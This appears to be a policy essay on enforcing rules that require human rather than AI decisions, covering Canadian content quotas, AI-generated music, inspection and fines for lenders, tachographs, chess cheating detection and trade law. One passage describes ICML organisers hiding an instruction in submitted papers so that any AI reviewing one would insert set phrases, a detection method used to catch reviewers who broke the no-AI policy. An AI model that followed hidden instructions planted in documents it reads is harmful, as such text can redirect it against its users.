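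A share of a streaming catalogue guarantees even less of the audience's attention. If 3,000 of a service's 10,000 titles are European, but each gets a tenth as much viewing as the average foreign title, European works get about 4% of the viewing. A quota on a radio playlist reserves some of the audience's listening time, because the station chooses what plays next. A catalogue quota only guarantees that the works are available.

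The CRTC concluded that radio-style quotas would not suit most on-demand services, and wants those services to promote Canadian music or help pay for it instead. In May, the CRTC (2026) adopted a policy on making Canadian film and television easier to discover. Services will report how much Canadian work is available, how prominent it is and how much of it people consume, according to Fasken's *The CRTC releases three new policy decisions* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* (2026) reports that the CRTC is going ahead with its streaming rules even though they helped end trade talks with the United States.

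Radio stations therefore all face the same minimum, but they compete with streaming services that have none. In a letter to the regulator, the broadcasters' association CAB (2025) complained that radio policy had ignored this competition, and reported losses at four of the largest radio groups. Advertisers' move to the internet probably hurt them much more than the quota did. But when a station loses listeners because of the Canadian songs it plays, some of those listeners go to rivals that the quota doesn't apply to.

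### Can an AI be Canadian?

Broadcasters disagreed about whether AI-made work should count as Canadian. One group of independent broadcasters argued that AI material should not affect a work's status if the people using the tools were Canadian. Unions and creators' groups wanted AI to remain a support tool.

The CRTC decided in November 2025 that humans should fill the key creative positions in film and television, and that they may use AI to help them but should keep creative control. The regulator said it wanted to support work and pay for Canadian creators, a reason the American rail regulator could not have given for requiring two-person crews. The CRTC did not set detailed rules on AI, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026) points out.

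Suppose Canadians direct, write and star in a film that can earn up to nine points, and AI does the photography, music and editing. The film scores six and still passes the points test. If AI also directs and writes, the film earns only two points, for its two human leads, and fails.

That second result depends on counting jobs done by AI as jobs the film uses. The points system leaves out jobs that a production doesn't have, so a producer might claim that the film has no director or screenwriter and its two leads have earned two points out of two. The CRTC's insistence on humans suggests that it would reject this claim, but the policy doesn't specify how to count such jobs. The EU's test has a similar gap, because if three Europeans make a film with AI, all of its human workers are European, however little of the work they did.

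Music is less settled. In February 2025, the CRTC asked when AI-generated music could be attributed to a Canadian, and whether broadcasters should have to disclose their use of AI. It also proposed dropping the performance test, because it is very hard to verify where a recording took place, and requiring two of the remaining three. If AI contributions earn nothing, the two versions treat songs differently:

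| Song | Current rule: two of four | Proposed rule: two of three |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian writes the music and lyrics, and an AI sings | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| An AI writes the music and lyrics, and a Canadian records the song in Canada | Qualifies | Fails |
| A Canadian writes the lyrics, and an AI composes and sings | Fails | Fails |

A song written by a human and sung by an AI would therefore count under both versions, even though a singer has lost the job. It would not count under a quota meant to protect performers. France's quota doesn't obviously exclude either kind of song, since an AI can sing in French.

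If Canada attributed AI music to whoever generated it, stations might be able to meet their quota with songs they generated themselves. The radio regulations define "Canadian" to include anyone licensed to run a station, so under a literal reading, a station that generated 35% of its songs could claim to be their Canadian composer and lyricist.

Radio executives were still waiting for the results of the music review in September 2026, a year after its hearing, according to Cridland (2026), in *What's the CRTC even doing?*

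### Many uploads, few listeners

AI music grew quickly in the meantime. The streaming service Deezer estimated in April 2025 that it received about 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 18% of uploads, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. By January 2026 the figure was 60,000, or 39%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. In October it was nearly 90,000, and more than half of uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

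People haven't uploaded less music as a result. The first two sets of figures imply about 91,000 non-AI tracks a day in April 2025 and 94,000 in January 2026.

Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of Deezer's streams, and the company found that up to 85% of those were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters use bots to play tracks they have uploaded, which takes royalties from a pool that all artists share. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fake. If 85% of the AI streams are fake, genuine listening to AI music is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. This figure is low partly because Deezer keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations.

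A quota reserving 90% of streams for human music would currently change nothing on Deezer, but reserving 90% of uploads would force the service to turn away tens of thousands of tracks a day that hardly anyone plays. The case for a quota is stronger for background playlists and radio, where someone other than the listener picks the songs and might pick the cheapest ones.

Labels could help listeners who care whether music is human-made choose for themselves. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% of 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Among those who use streaming services, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. The two groups are different, but many listeners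 evidently don't know what they are hearing. Deezer already labels AI music and plans, by the end of 2026, to let users exclude it from their searches.

If enough listeners use such filters, human musicians will lose fewer listeners to AI and have less need for a quota. But listeners who don't mind AI will leave the filter off, and a service that adds labels may lose them to one that doesn't.

### Proving that a person wrote it

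Documents can prove most of what national quotas require, an advantage that a human-made quota would lack. A passport shows that a composer is Canadian, and a contract shows who directed a film. Stations still need help with the paperwork. In October 2026, the CRTC (2026) launched a free database of Canadian songs that combines information from several industry sources.

Documents are weak evidence of human authorship. A songwriter who signs lyrics written by an AI gets the same credit as one who spent a month writing their own. Dozens of people on a film set can confirm that an actor turned up, but a screenwriter works alone. The CRTC's rule for shared jobs requires at least 80% of the people in the job to be Canadian, but it doesn't measure how much of the script each of them wrote.

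Detection software examines the recording instead. Deezer's tool recognises music from popular generators such as Suno and Udio, and the company says the tool is getting better at recognising music from unfamiliar ones. People are much worse at this. In a 2025 test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of participants could not tell them apart.

But a recording doesn't show who wrote the song. If a person sings an AI's composition with human musicians, the tool has no synthetic sound to detect. If a songwriter has an AI generate the recording of a song they wrote, the tool may flag it, even though it would qualify under MAPL. And if the tool wrongly flagged even 1% of 90,000 human-made tracks a day, 900 of those tracks would lose their place in the quota.

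### Who gets the reserved share

Quotas also tend to favour artists who are already famous, since stations can fill them most safely with songs their listeners know. Cridland complains of "the same old songs" on Canadian radio. Since 2022, the CRTC has expected commercial stations to give 5% of their songs to Canadian emerging artists, defined as those within four years of their first commercial release. Very few stations did so in the first year. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Canadian Radio and the Music Industry* reports that record companies in Quebec have had a similar complaint about style, saying that stations there played little French-language music except solo singers.

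A quota for human-made songs could favour established artists even more. A song released in 1985 cannot have been made by a modern AI generator, but a new song by an unknown artist might have been, so a station that feared a fine would play the older one. France's requirement that stations play new talents and new releases would work against this, but it would also make stations rely on the songs whose human authorship is hardest to prove.

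## Detecting and punishing breaches

In the two-lender game, a lender that secretly delegates while its rival complies gains c + t − v. A fine deters it only if

p × F > c + t − v,

where p is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine. With the original numbers the gain is 2, so if the regulator catches one cheat in ten, the fine must exceed 20, which is twice a lender's whole profit. If better AI raises c from 1 to 2.5, the gain becomes 3.5 and the fine must exceed 35. A lender whose owners don't care who decides gains 5 even before the AI improves, so deterring it takes a fine of more than 50.

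A lender can't pay more than it owns, so at some point the regulator has to catch more cheats instead of raising the fine. If a lender can pay at most 20 and gains 3.5 by cheating, the regulator has to catch more than 17.5% of cheats to deter it. Hollow compliance, where a clerk signs everything, is harder to deter. The lender gains only 1.8, but if the regulator can prove this just one time in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 180, far more than the 20 the lender can pay.

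Some owners will keep a rule they could profitably break, as long as they think their competitors are keeping it too. These conditional cooperators stop complying once they believe others are cheating, partly because they resent being exploited and partly because an honest lender facing a cheat gets 9 instead of 13. Suppose there are ten lenders. The first cheats whatever happens, the second cheats once it believes that one other does, the third once it believes that two do, and so on. The first lender's cheating can then lead all ten to cheat. A false rumour of cheating could have the same effect, so a regulator has a reason to publish its findings even when it finds little cheating.

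### Nobody to complain

Borrowers can't tell whether a loan officer decided their application, because the letter is the same either way. If the law requires the officer's reasons, AI can write those too. A rejected applicant might want to complain but doesn't know whether there was a breach, whereas a mill hand who had to work past the legal hour knew it and could tell an inspector. The lender and the borrower may both prefer the breach, since the lender saves money and the borrower gets an answer sooner.

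The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had a similar problem in 2026. Researchers review one another's papers for the conference, and some had agreed to do so without AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper for any AI reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. Human readers would not see the instruction. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

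The organizers caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had been assigned to the group that promised not to. The detection trick was easy to get round and was publicly known for almost the whole review period. It probably caught only people who gave the whole paper to an AI and copied out the answer, so the true number of breaches was presumably higher. ICLR, another AI conference, lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result, which leaves less to detect but gives up on purely human review.

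### What an inspector can find out

A regulator of lenders would have several tools:

| Tool | What it can prove | How a lender can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped records | How long a file stayed open, and what the officer entered first | Files stay open while nobody reads them |
| Sampling of decisions | Whether the files contain evidence and reasons | AI writes the reasons |
| Interviews with officers | Whether they understand the work | Officers rehearse, or repeat the AI's arguments |
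| Unannounced test cases | Whether anything in the process catches errors | A second AI looks for the errors |
| Protection for informants | What managers told their staff to do | The lender employs few people who could inform |
| Personal liability for signatories | Who answers for a decision | The lender finds a signatory with little to lose |
| A limit on decisions per person | Whether officers had enough time | Officers sit idle while the AI decides |

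Records are most useful when the inspector also knows how often the AI is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing a reviewer's rate of overruling the machine with the machine's measured error rate. If an AI errs in 2% of 1,000 files and the officer never disagrees, the officer has approved about 20 mistakes. A high correction rate isn't necessarily a good sign either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so somebody has to read the cases. Agreeing with the AI takes no work if officers must give written reasons only for disagreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring written reasons for both and auditing a sample of the agreements.

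Sampling more files helps only if the inspector can recognise a breach. Suppose a lender secretly delegates 5% of its decisions. An inspector who reads 50 files and can recognise any breach has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If the inspector can recognise only one breach in ten, the chance falls to 22%.

Inspectors can avoid this difficulty by using test cases with planted errors, because they then know the right answer. An officer who normally catches half of such errors would miss ten in a row about once in a thousand times, so ten misses are strong evidence that the officer signs everything. Catching all ten is much weaker evidence that the officer is doing the checking, because a machine might be doing it instead. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

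Informants can report what never gets into the records, such as a manager's instruction to approve everything. But the more a lender automates, the fewer employees it has who could inform. If each employee who knows about a breach has a 5% chance of reporting it, a lender with 100 such employees will almost certainly be exposed, while one with two has about a 10% chance of being exposed.

Personal liability works because a signatory usually gets little of the profit from cheating. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer who breaks the AI policy may lose every paper they have co-authored, a severe penalty compared with the few hours saved. A loan officer who could lose a licence would have a similar reason to refuse to sign. But junior staff may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for decisions their managers imposed on them. Liability also discourages informants, since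 an officer who has signed falsely can't report the lender without confessing. A law could make the manager who sets the caseload sign as well, and pardon the first person to come forward.

Unlike the other tools, a limit on decisions per person reduces the gain from cheating. If nobody may decide more than 40 applications a day, a lender with 2,000 a day has to employ 50 officers however they spend their time, so secret delegation saves almost no wages. With c close to zero, the gain from cheating in the game falls from 2 to about 1. An inspector can also check compliance with the limit mostly from the payroll.

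All these tools depend on a clear definition of the offence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the company is allowed to justify it afterwards. Even a large fine for failing to exercise "meaningful" judgement may deter very little if lawyers can argue for years about what "meaningful" means.

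### Tachographs

Lorry drivers in the European Union must take breaks and rest periods, and a haulier whose drivers skip them can deliver sooner. The EU's main tool against this is the tachograph, a device that records when the vehicle moves and who is driving.

Member states must check at least 3% of drivers' working days. In 2021 and 2022 they checked 4.7%, or 111.7 million days, and found about 3.03 million offences, according to a European Commission report reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024). Six states missed the minimum. Inspectors found 2.11 offences per 100 days checked at the roadside and 3.81 at companies' premises. This suggests that a regulator of lenders would also do better to examine a lender's records in bulk than to check single decisions. Neither rate measures how many drivers break the rules, since inspectors may choose the vehicles and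 companies they suspect.

Some drivers or their employers tamper with the tachograph. In one week of checks on about 329,000 trucks and buses across Europe, police found 796 manipulated digital tachographs, or one in every 414 vehicles, according to ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*. The count excludes any tampering that police missed. According to the European Labour Authority's *inspection innovations used during road transport inspections*, newer tachographs let inspectors read some data from a passing vehicle and decide whether to stop it.

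A second error can occur without tampering. The tachograph senses whether the vehicle is moving, but when the vehicle is parked, the driver has to enter whether the time is work or rest. The Commission's report notes that drivers' unloading work is often recorded as rest. Similarly, a loan officer's computer can detect that a file is open, but not whether the officer is working on it.

Enforcement also depends on trained inspectors and their equipment. Between 2019–20 and 2021–22, the number of EU inspectors trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the equipment they had for this fell by more than a third. Drivers who are caught can still face immediate penalties. When the duty to fit tachographs reached some vans in July 2026, German police fined the drivers of three vans without one and stopped them from driving on until they complied, Trans.info reports. A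 regulator that could suspend a lender's automated system the same day might need a smaller fine to deter breaches.

### Computer help in chess

Chess players may not consult a computer during a game, although free software now plays better than the world champion. This rule is much like a human-involvement mandate, because a move looks the same whether a person or a computer chose it.

The international chess federation, FIDE, looks for players whose moves are too good. Its approved method comes from the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. Regan (2025) explains in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* that a player rated about 2100 should choose the computer's top-ranked move about 50 times in 100, with a standard deviation of about 5. A score equivalent to 65 has odds of about 1 in 750, so a large event should produce one or two such scores from honest players. A fuller test then allows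 for how hard each position was.

Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a result 5 standard deviations above expectation in face-to-face chess creates a presumption of cheating, which the player has to rebut. Honest play would produce such a result about 1 time in 3.5 million. Online the threshold is 4.25, or about 1 in 100,000. A result 2.5 standard deviations above expectation can support other evidence, such as video.

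The online threshold is lower because online cheating is more common. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in person and about one in 50 online. Suppose a test catches every cheat and wrongly flags one honest player in 1,000. Among 10,000 players, it would flag one cheat and about ten honest players in person, compared with 200 cheats and about ten honest players online. A lending regulator would also need to know roughly how common cheating was to interpret a suspicious score.

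Strict thresholds protect honest players but let careful cheats through. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two weak chess programs play each other while a very strong one occasionally advised White. With a win scored as 1, help on one well-chosen move raised White's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and help on two raised it to 0.82. Nobody has run the same test with human players. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, point out that Regan's count of matching moves doesn't account for when they occur, so a cheat can take help in the hardest positions and play worse elsewhere. Their own test measures whether a player's accuracy rises in difficult positions. In simulations it caught 98% of blatant cheats but almost none of the subtle ones.

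Computer help on two moves can decide a chess game, but a lender saves wages roughly in proportion to the number of files it delegates to AI, so it would have to cheat on many of them to gain much. A trading firm or an army might gain a lot from delegating one decision at the right moment, and would be much harder to catch.

Statistical methods also miss many cheaters whom other methods catch. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, by TarjeiJS, covers a year of a Chess.com prize event. The site closed the accounts of 3.6% of the 674 players who had ever done better than its model predicted (about 24 players) and 0.7% of the 3,666 who never had (about 26). Roughly half of those caught had therefore never beaten the model's prediction. The site estimates that fewer than 2% of players cheat in most of these events. It also decided to make such closures public, which may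 reassure honest players that cheaters get caught.

Opponents also help detect cheating. *Fair Play Update* (2026), a Chess.com notice, lists more than 1.2 million reports of foul play and 152,000 account closures in January 2026. But rivals can accuse innocent people. In July 2026, FIDE's ethics commission banned the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over his public campaign about online cheating. According to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), he had used his own unvalidated statistics to link named players to cheating. One of them, David Navara, described panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. The commission was unanimous about bullying but split on whether the accusations were reckless, and Kramnik has appealed. Competing lenders would have a financial motive to accuse each other, so a regulator should probably take their reports privately,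 as FIDE does.

A regulator might be able to use Regan's method on loan officers. Suppose officers working without AI reach the same decision as the AI on 85% of files. Over 500 files, an officer should match it about 425 times, with a standard deviation of about 8. An officer who matches it 490 times is about eight standard deviations above the expected number. The test works only if officers have to record a decision before they see the AI's, because otherwise honest officers will agree with it more often too. A lender could try to evade the test by having its software disagree with the AI at random, but it would then make some worse loans.

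### Slowing the clock for everyone

A regulator can also reduce the gains from cheating. The best-known design for this comes from financial markets, where firms spend heavily to trade a few thousandths of a second before their rivals.

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When the price of a futures contract on an American share index moves in Chicago, a fund traded in New York that tracks the same index is briefly at the wrong price, and the first trader to react takes the profit. The median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but their profitability stayed the same, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. Spending on speed changed which traders made the profit.

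*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) proposed collecting orders and settling them together in an auction at a single price, for example once a second. Their 2015 article uses a tenth of a second as its example. At that interval, a trader who is one millisecond faster benefits only if news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, which happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise, traders have to compete on price.

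A similar rule for loans might forbid any lender to answer an application before noon the next day. A decision an AI made in two minutes and one an officer made in three hours would reach the borrower at the same time. Suppose a lone delegator takes 4 from its rival, and 3 of that comes from speed. The rule cuts t to 1, so c + t − v falls from 2 to −1, and lenders that value human decisions at 3 would keep their officers without any mandate. If c later rose to 2.5, the gain from cheating would be 0.5. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would need to exceed 5, compared with 35 without the rule.

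The rule is also much easier to enforce than a mandate, because every borrower can see when the answer arrives. But people who need money today have to wait, and lenders with no interest in human judgement may still use AI. The rule can't help a ship's crew under missile attack, because the enemy controls how much time the crew has to respond.

### Taxes and subsidies

In the two-lender game, a tax on automated decisions requires the same expected fine as a mandate. A tax above 2 stops a lender from delegating openly, but the lender can still delegate and report the decisions as human, so the expected fine for false reporting must also be above 2. Unlike a mandate, the tax gives a lender with an unusually strong reason to delegate a lawful way to do so, and paying it is better for the lender than lying as long as the expected fine is higher than the tax.

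The advantage of subsidizing lenders that employ loan officers is that they have to open their books to claim the money. Lenders that value human decisions would employ loan officers for a subsidy of more than 2 each, and even indifferent lenders would do so for more than 5. Taxpayers would have to pay more as AI improved. A lender could also collect the subsidy for a clerk who signs everything, gaining the same 1.8 as before, so inspectors would still have to find out whether the people on the payroll decide anything.

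## Trade measures against competitors abroad

A regulator can inspect and fine only the lenders it has power over. Suppose the second lender is in another country, faces no mandate, and lends over the internet to the first lender's customers. If the first lender must employ loan officers while the foreign lender keeps delegating to AI, the first lender's payoff in the two-lender game falls from 11 to 9, whereas a rule that bound both lenders would have raised it to 13.

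A mandate for human decision-making puts domestic firms at a disadvantage to foreign firms only where the two compete. New Jersey requires attendants to pump petrol, but its stations face no foreign competition because drivers buy fuel locally. Loans, insurance and films, however, are easily sold across borders.

### Exclude, charge or regulate

A government has three main ways to stop foreign firms from undercutting a mandate, and the European Union has a precedent for each:

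| Remedy | Precedent | What happens to a foreign lender that delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | Ban on goods made with forced labour | It may not lend in the country |
| Charge it for the difference | Carbon border charge | It may lend, but pays roughly what it saves on loan officers |
| Apply domestic duties to it | AI Act | It must have officers decide, or face the same fines as a domestic lender |

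**Exclusion.** The EU's ban on goods made with forced labour covers all products, wherever they come from, and also forbids exporting such goods, according to the EU Retail Platform's *The Forced Labour Regulation* (2025). It applies from 14 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice. Its designers faced the same difficulty as a lending regulator, because a shirt sewn by a forced worker looks like any other shirt.

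Mondaq's *The EU Forced Labour Regulation* explains that authorities will start with the cases that appear most severe and involve the most goods. They need a substantiated concern to open a full investigation, and they bear the burden of proof. But if a company refuses to cooperate, they can hold that against it and then order it to withdraw and dispose of the goods. American law is tougher on goods from China's Xinjiang region, presuming that they involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. A mandate for human decision-making could include a similar presumption against lenders from countries without such a mandate, though an honest lender there might struggle to rebut it.

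Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other products have owed the EU a charge for the carbon dioxide released in making them. The price follows the EU's carbon market, and importers can subtract any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, emitting a tonne costs €80 in the EU, and the steelmaker has paid €20 a tonne at home. Once the charge is fully phased in, the importer will owe 2 × (80 − 20) = €120. Importers without verified emissions figures have to use default values, which gives foreign producers a reason to disclose their emissions data.

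Human decisions have no market price, so a government would have to estimate what a foreign lender saves on wages. Even a charge based on a correct estimate would not offset the foreign lender's advantage in speed. If speed accounts for 3 of the 4 in profit that the foreign lender takes from the first lender, it would still take those 3 after the charge cancelled its wage savings. The first lender would get 10, more than the 9 it would get without the charge but less than the 11 it had before the mandate. The government could remove the speed advantage by forbidding every lender, foreign or domestic, to answer before noon the next day.

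The AI Act applies to suppliers and users of AI in other countries if the system's output is used in the EU. This stops a European bank from escaping the Act by having a contractor abroad score its applicants. A foreign supplier of a high-risk system must also appoint a representative in the EU, so that regulators have someone to contact. Once the Act's human-oversight duties start to apply, they will cover such suppliers too. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for most breaches, but the EU may struggle to collect from a company with no assets there.

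### Cars made by well-paid workers

The nearest precedent for a rule on human labour content is in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in July 2020. To cross their borders duty-free, a passenger car must get at least 40% of its value from high-wage work, and a truck at least 45%. Parts and assembly count as high-wage work if they come from plants where production workers earn an average of at least $16 an hour.

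According to the US Trade Representative's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), carmakers can earn up to 10 percentage points toward the high-wage threshold for their spending on wages in research and information technology, and 5 more for having a high-wage engine, transmission or battery plant. A carmaker with all 15 points needs only 25% of a car's value to come from high-wage production. If a mandate on insurance gave similar credits, an insurer might meet part of its human quota by counting the salaries of the engineers who automate its claims.

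The rule also doesn't measure how much of the work people do. If a plant's average wage is high enough, everything it makes counts, even if robots make nearly all of it. Suppose a plant pays 80 workers $10 an hour and 20 workers $25, an average of $13. If it replaces 50 of the $10 workers with machines, the average rises to $16 and the plant qualifies. A mandate meant to keep people making decisions would therefore have to count the decisions they make rather than their wages.

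A car that failed the wage rule originally faced only the ordinary US duty of 2.5%, or $750 on a $30,000 car. A carmaker could pay the duty if complying would cost more. The share of vehicle imports from Canada and Mexico claiming duty-free treatment fell from 99.5% in 2019, under the previous agreement, to 91.8% in 2023. The wage rule was only part of the reason, because other requirements had also become stricter.

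In April 2025 the United States added a 25% tariff on imported cars. Cars that meet the agreement's rules can pay it only on their non-American content. If half the value of a $30,000 car is American, qualifying now saves $3,750 on top of the $750. The share claiming duty-free treatment rose to 94.7% in 2025. However, it had started to recover a year earlier, and a change in how officials process import records may explain some of the increase.

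Little is known about compliance with the wage rule. Between December 2020 and December 2025, US officials reviewed 219 wage certificates for errors and omissions but completed only two full audits, both in 2025. The two carmakers audited both passed, and two more audits were under way in mid-2026. The audits were difficult, partly because suppliers were still learning what records to keep.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to American unions, objects that companies largely certify their own compliance and that the $16 threshold doesn't rise with inflation. The threshold had lost 7% of its real value when the institute testified, and has now lost about a fifth. Inflation would not erode a mandate that required, for example, 20 minutes of human attention per claim, though the mandate would become more expensive relative to AI.

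### Rules about how a thing was made

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to treat imported goods worse than "like" domestic goods, or one member's goods worse than another's. Shrimp caught by methods that drown sea turtles may count as "like" shrimp caught by methods that don't. Rules about production methods are therefore open to challenge when the method leaves no trace in the product, which is usually true of human decision-making.

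The leading case concerns a 1989 US law that barred shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, in practice by requiring nets with an escape hatch. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the law could fall under an exception for conserving natural resources, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had insisted that other countries adopt essentially its own programme, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the four complainants only four months. It then began to accept other programmes that protected turtles about as well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

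A government defending a mandate would more likely rely on the exception for measures necessary to protect public morals, since it could not claim to be conserving a natural resource. The EU used the morals exception to defend its ban on seal products, and in 2014 the Appellate Body agreed that Europeans' concern for seals was a moral one. It still faulted the EU for exempting Inuit hunts in a way that mainly helped Greenland. To defend a mandate on loans, the government would need evidence that its public morally objects to machines deciding them and that a milder measure, such as a label, would not be enough.

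Trade rules are looser for services, including loans and insurance. A country owes foreign suppliers equal treatment only in the sectors it has promised to open, and it may take reasonable measures to protect policyholders and the financial system. The public-morals exception also applies to services. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that a US ban on online gambling could protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that the ban also stopped American companies from taking remote bets on horse races. A mandate would be vulnerable in the same way if it let domestic insurers automate decisions that foreign insurers had to leave to people.

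### A foreign insurer

Suppose a country allows only people to refuse household insurance claims. A foreign insurer sells policies there online and lets AI decide all its claims. It refuses 100,000 of them a year. If a reviewer earning $30 an hour would take 20 minutes on each refusal, the insurer saves $10 per refusal, or $1 million a year.

Customs officers can do nothing about this, because no goods cross the border. The financial regulator can do more, because most countries require an insurer to have a licence to sell household policies, and often to sell them through a local branch. The regulator could make human review a condition of the licence and require the branch to keep claim files, reviewers' names and caseloads. The payroll should show about 33,000 hours of review, or roughly 20 full-time staff. The regulator could also submit fake claims with planted errors, as it would for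 a domestic insurer.

Evasion would then move to places the regulator can't easily see. A domestic insurer could hire a foreign company to handle its claims, and that company could delegate them to AI. To prevent this, the regulator would have to hold the licensed insurer responsible for its contractors. Customers might also buy from unlicensed insurers abroad, and to stop them, the government would have to block payments or prosecute its own citizens.

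The AI Act would not solve this case, because it lists AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI that decides household claims. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that sell to people in the EU, but it would generally require human review of a refusal only if the customer asked for it.

The regulator also has to decide where the reviewers may work. Requiring them to live in the country would make inspections easier but would be harder to defend under trade law, because an applicant's interest in a human decision doesn't depend on where the reviewer lives.

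### American tariffs over digital and cultural rules

Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because the United States has blocked appointments. A government that loses a case can often avoid the result by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. For a country considering a mandate on foreign firms, American tariffs are now probably a greater risk than a WTO ruling.

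Canada has twice backed away from charges on large digital companies after American objections. It dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, days after President Trump threatened to suspend trade talks, according to law professor Michael Geist's *Culture Off the Table?* (2026). In May 2026 its broadcasting regulator decided that large streaming services should pay 15% of their Canadian revenue towards Canadian content, triple the earlier rate. AP's *Canadian government tells regulator to back off on charging streamers* (2026) reports that the government reversed course in June, after complaints from the US ambassador and the streaming companies' trade group, and promised C$600 million of public money instead. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the reason was affordability, while his culture minister said American objections were not the only reason.

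Canada refused to give up its rules on promoting Canadian work, and its trade talks with the United States collapsed on 21 August. The United States imposed 50% duties on $28 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada prepared to retaliate in full, according to Baxter (2026), in *Five Things*. Parks (2026), in *Carney outlines last-minute issues with US-Canada trade negotiations*, reports that Carney also objected to American demands on car tariffs and on Canada's right to sign other trade deals. The United States denied that language was an issue, but Canada's ambassador said the dispute included French-language content on American streaming services, according to Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S*.

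The pressure continued in the autumn, when a group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple told US negotiators that it objected to the promotion rules and to Canada's streaming and news laws, according to Collins's *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (2026). In late November the US trade representative said a deal was close, according to Global News' *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says* (2026).

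Geist thinks the Canadian government has become willing to give up compulsory payments but not its power to regulate how culture is distributed and promoted. If other governments behave similarly, they might give up a charge on foreign insurers more readily than a licence condition, though one country's negotiations are weak evidence for this.

The US has threatened European governments too. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July, US lawmakers asked for a trade investigation of two EU laws on online platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices the same month, accusing the EU of unfairly fining American technology companies (CBS News, 2026,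 *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

None of these disputes was about who makes a decision, but the US government would probably see a mandate as another barrier to American technology. Many of the leading AI companies are American, and a mandate would reduce what foreign banks and insurers pay them to automate decisions.

### Protection by another name

Economists who favour free trade object more generally that a foreign insurer that settles claims faster and more cheaply is doing what competition is supposed to reward, and that a charge at the border makes customers pay to keep slower insurers in business. The North American car rules show how protecting one group can hurt another. The US International Trade Commission estimated that the agreement's car rules together had added about 5,400 American jobs in parts production by the end of 2024, but had cut production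 by about 15,000 vehicles and assembly jobs by about 300.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that the foreign insurer is cheaper partly because it skips the human decision-making that the country requires of everyone. If domestic insurers bear the cost of that requirement, a charge no larger than that cost gives them no advantage. This reply works only if inspectors are as strict at home as abroad. A badly estimated charge would also tax the part of a foreign insurer's advantage that comes from better management.

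The paperwork may hurt poorer exporters most. American parts suppliers told the US trade representative that small firms often have no trade-compliance staff, and one estimated a 25% increase in compliance issues under the new agreement. A small insurer in Kenya would find it even harder to satisfy a European inspector. Governments can pay for training and audits, and they can exempt small sellers, as the EU's carbon charge does for importers of less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year.

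A mandate could help some poorer countries if reviewers may work anywhere. At $5 an hour, the 20-minute review costs about $1.67 instead of $10. Without a mandate, people in both Manila and Munich might lose that work to AI. But firms in countries with few trained reviewers would lose the chance to use AI to catch up.

### Customers and enemies elsewhere

Import rules do not protect a firm's sales abroad. Suppose a share x of the first lender's business is in countries where its rivals are free to delegate, and border measures fully protect the rest. The lender then loses 4x to those rivals, and its payoff under the mandate is 13 − 4x. This exceeds the 11 it would get without the mandate only if x is below one half, so a lender that does most of its business in such countries would be better off without the mandate.

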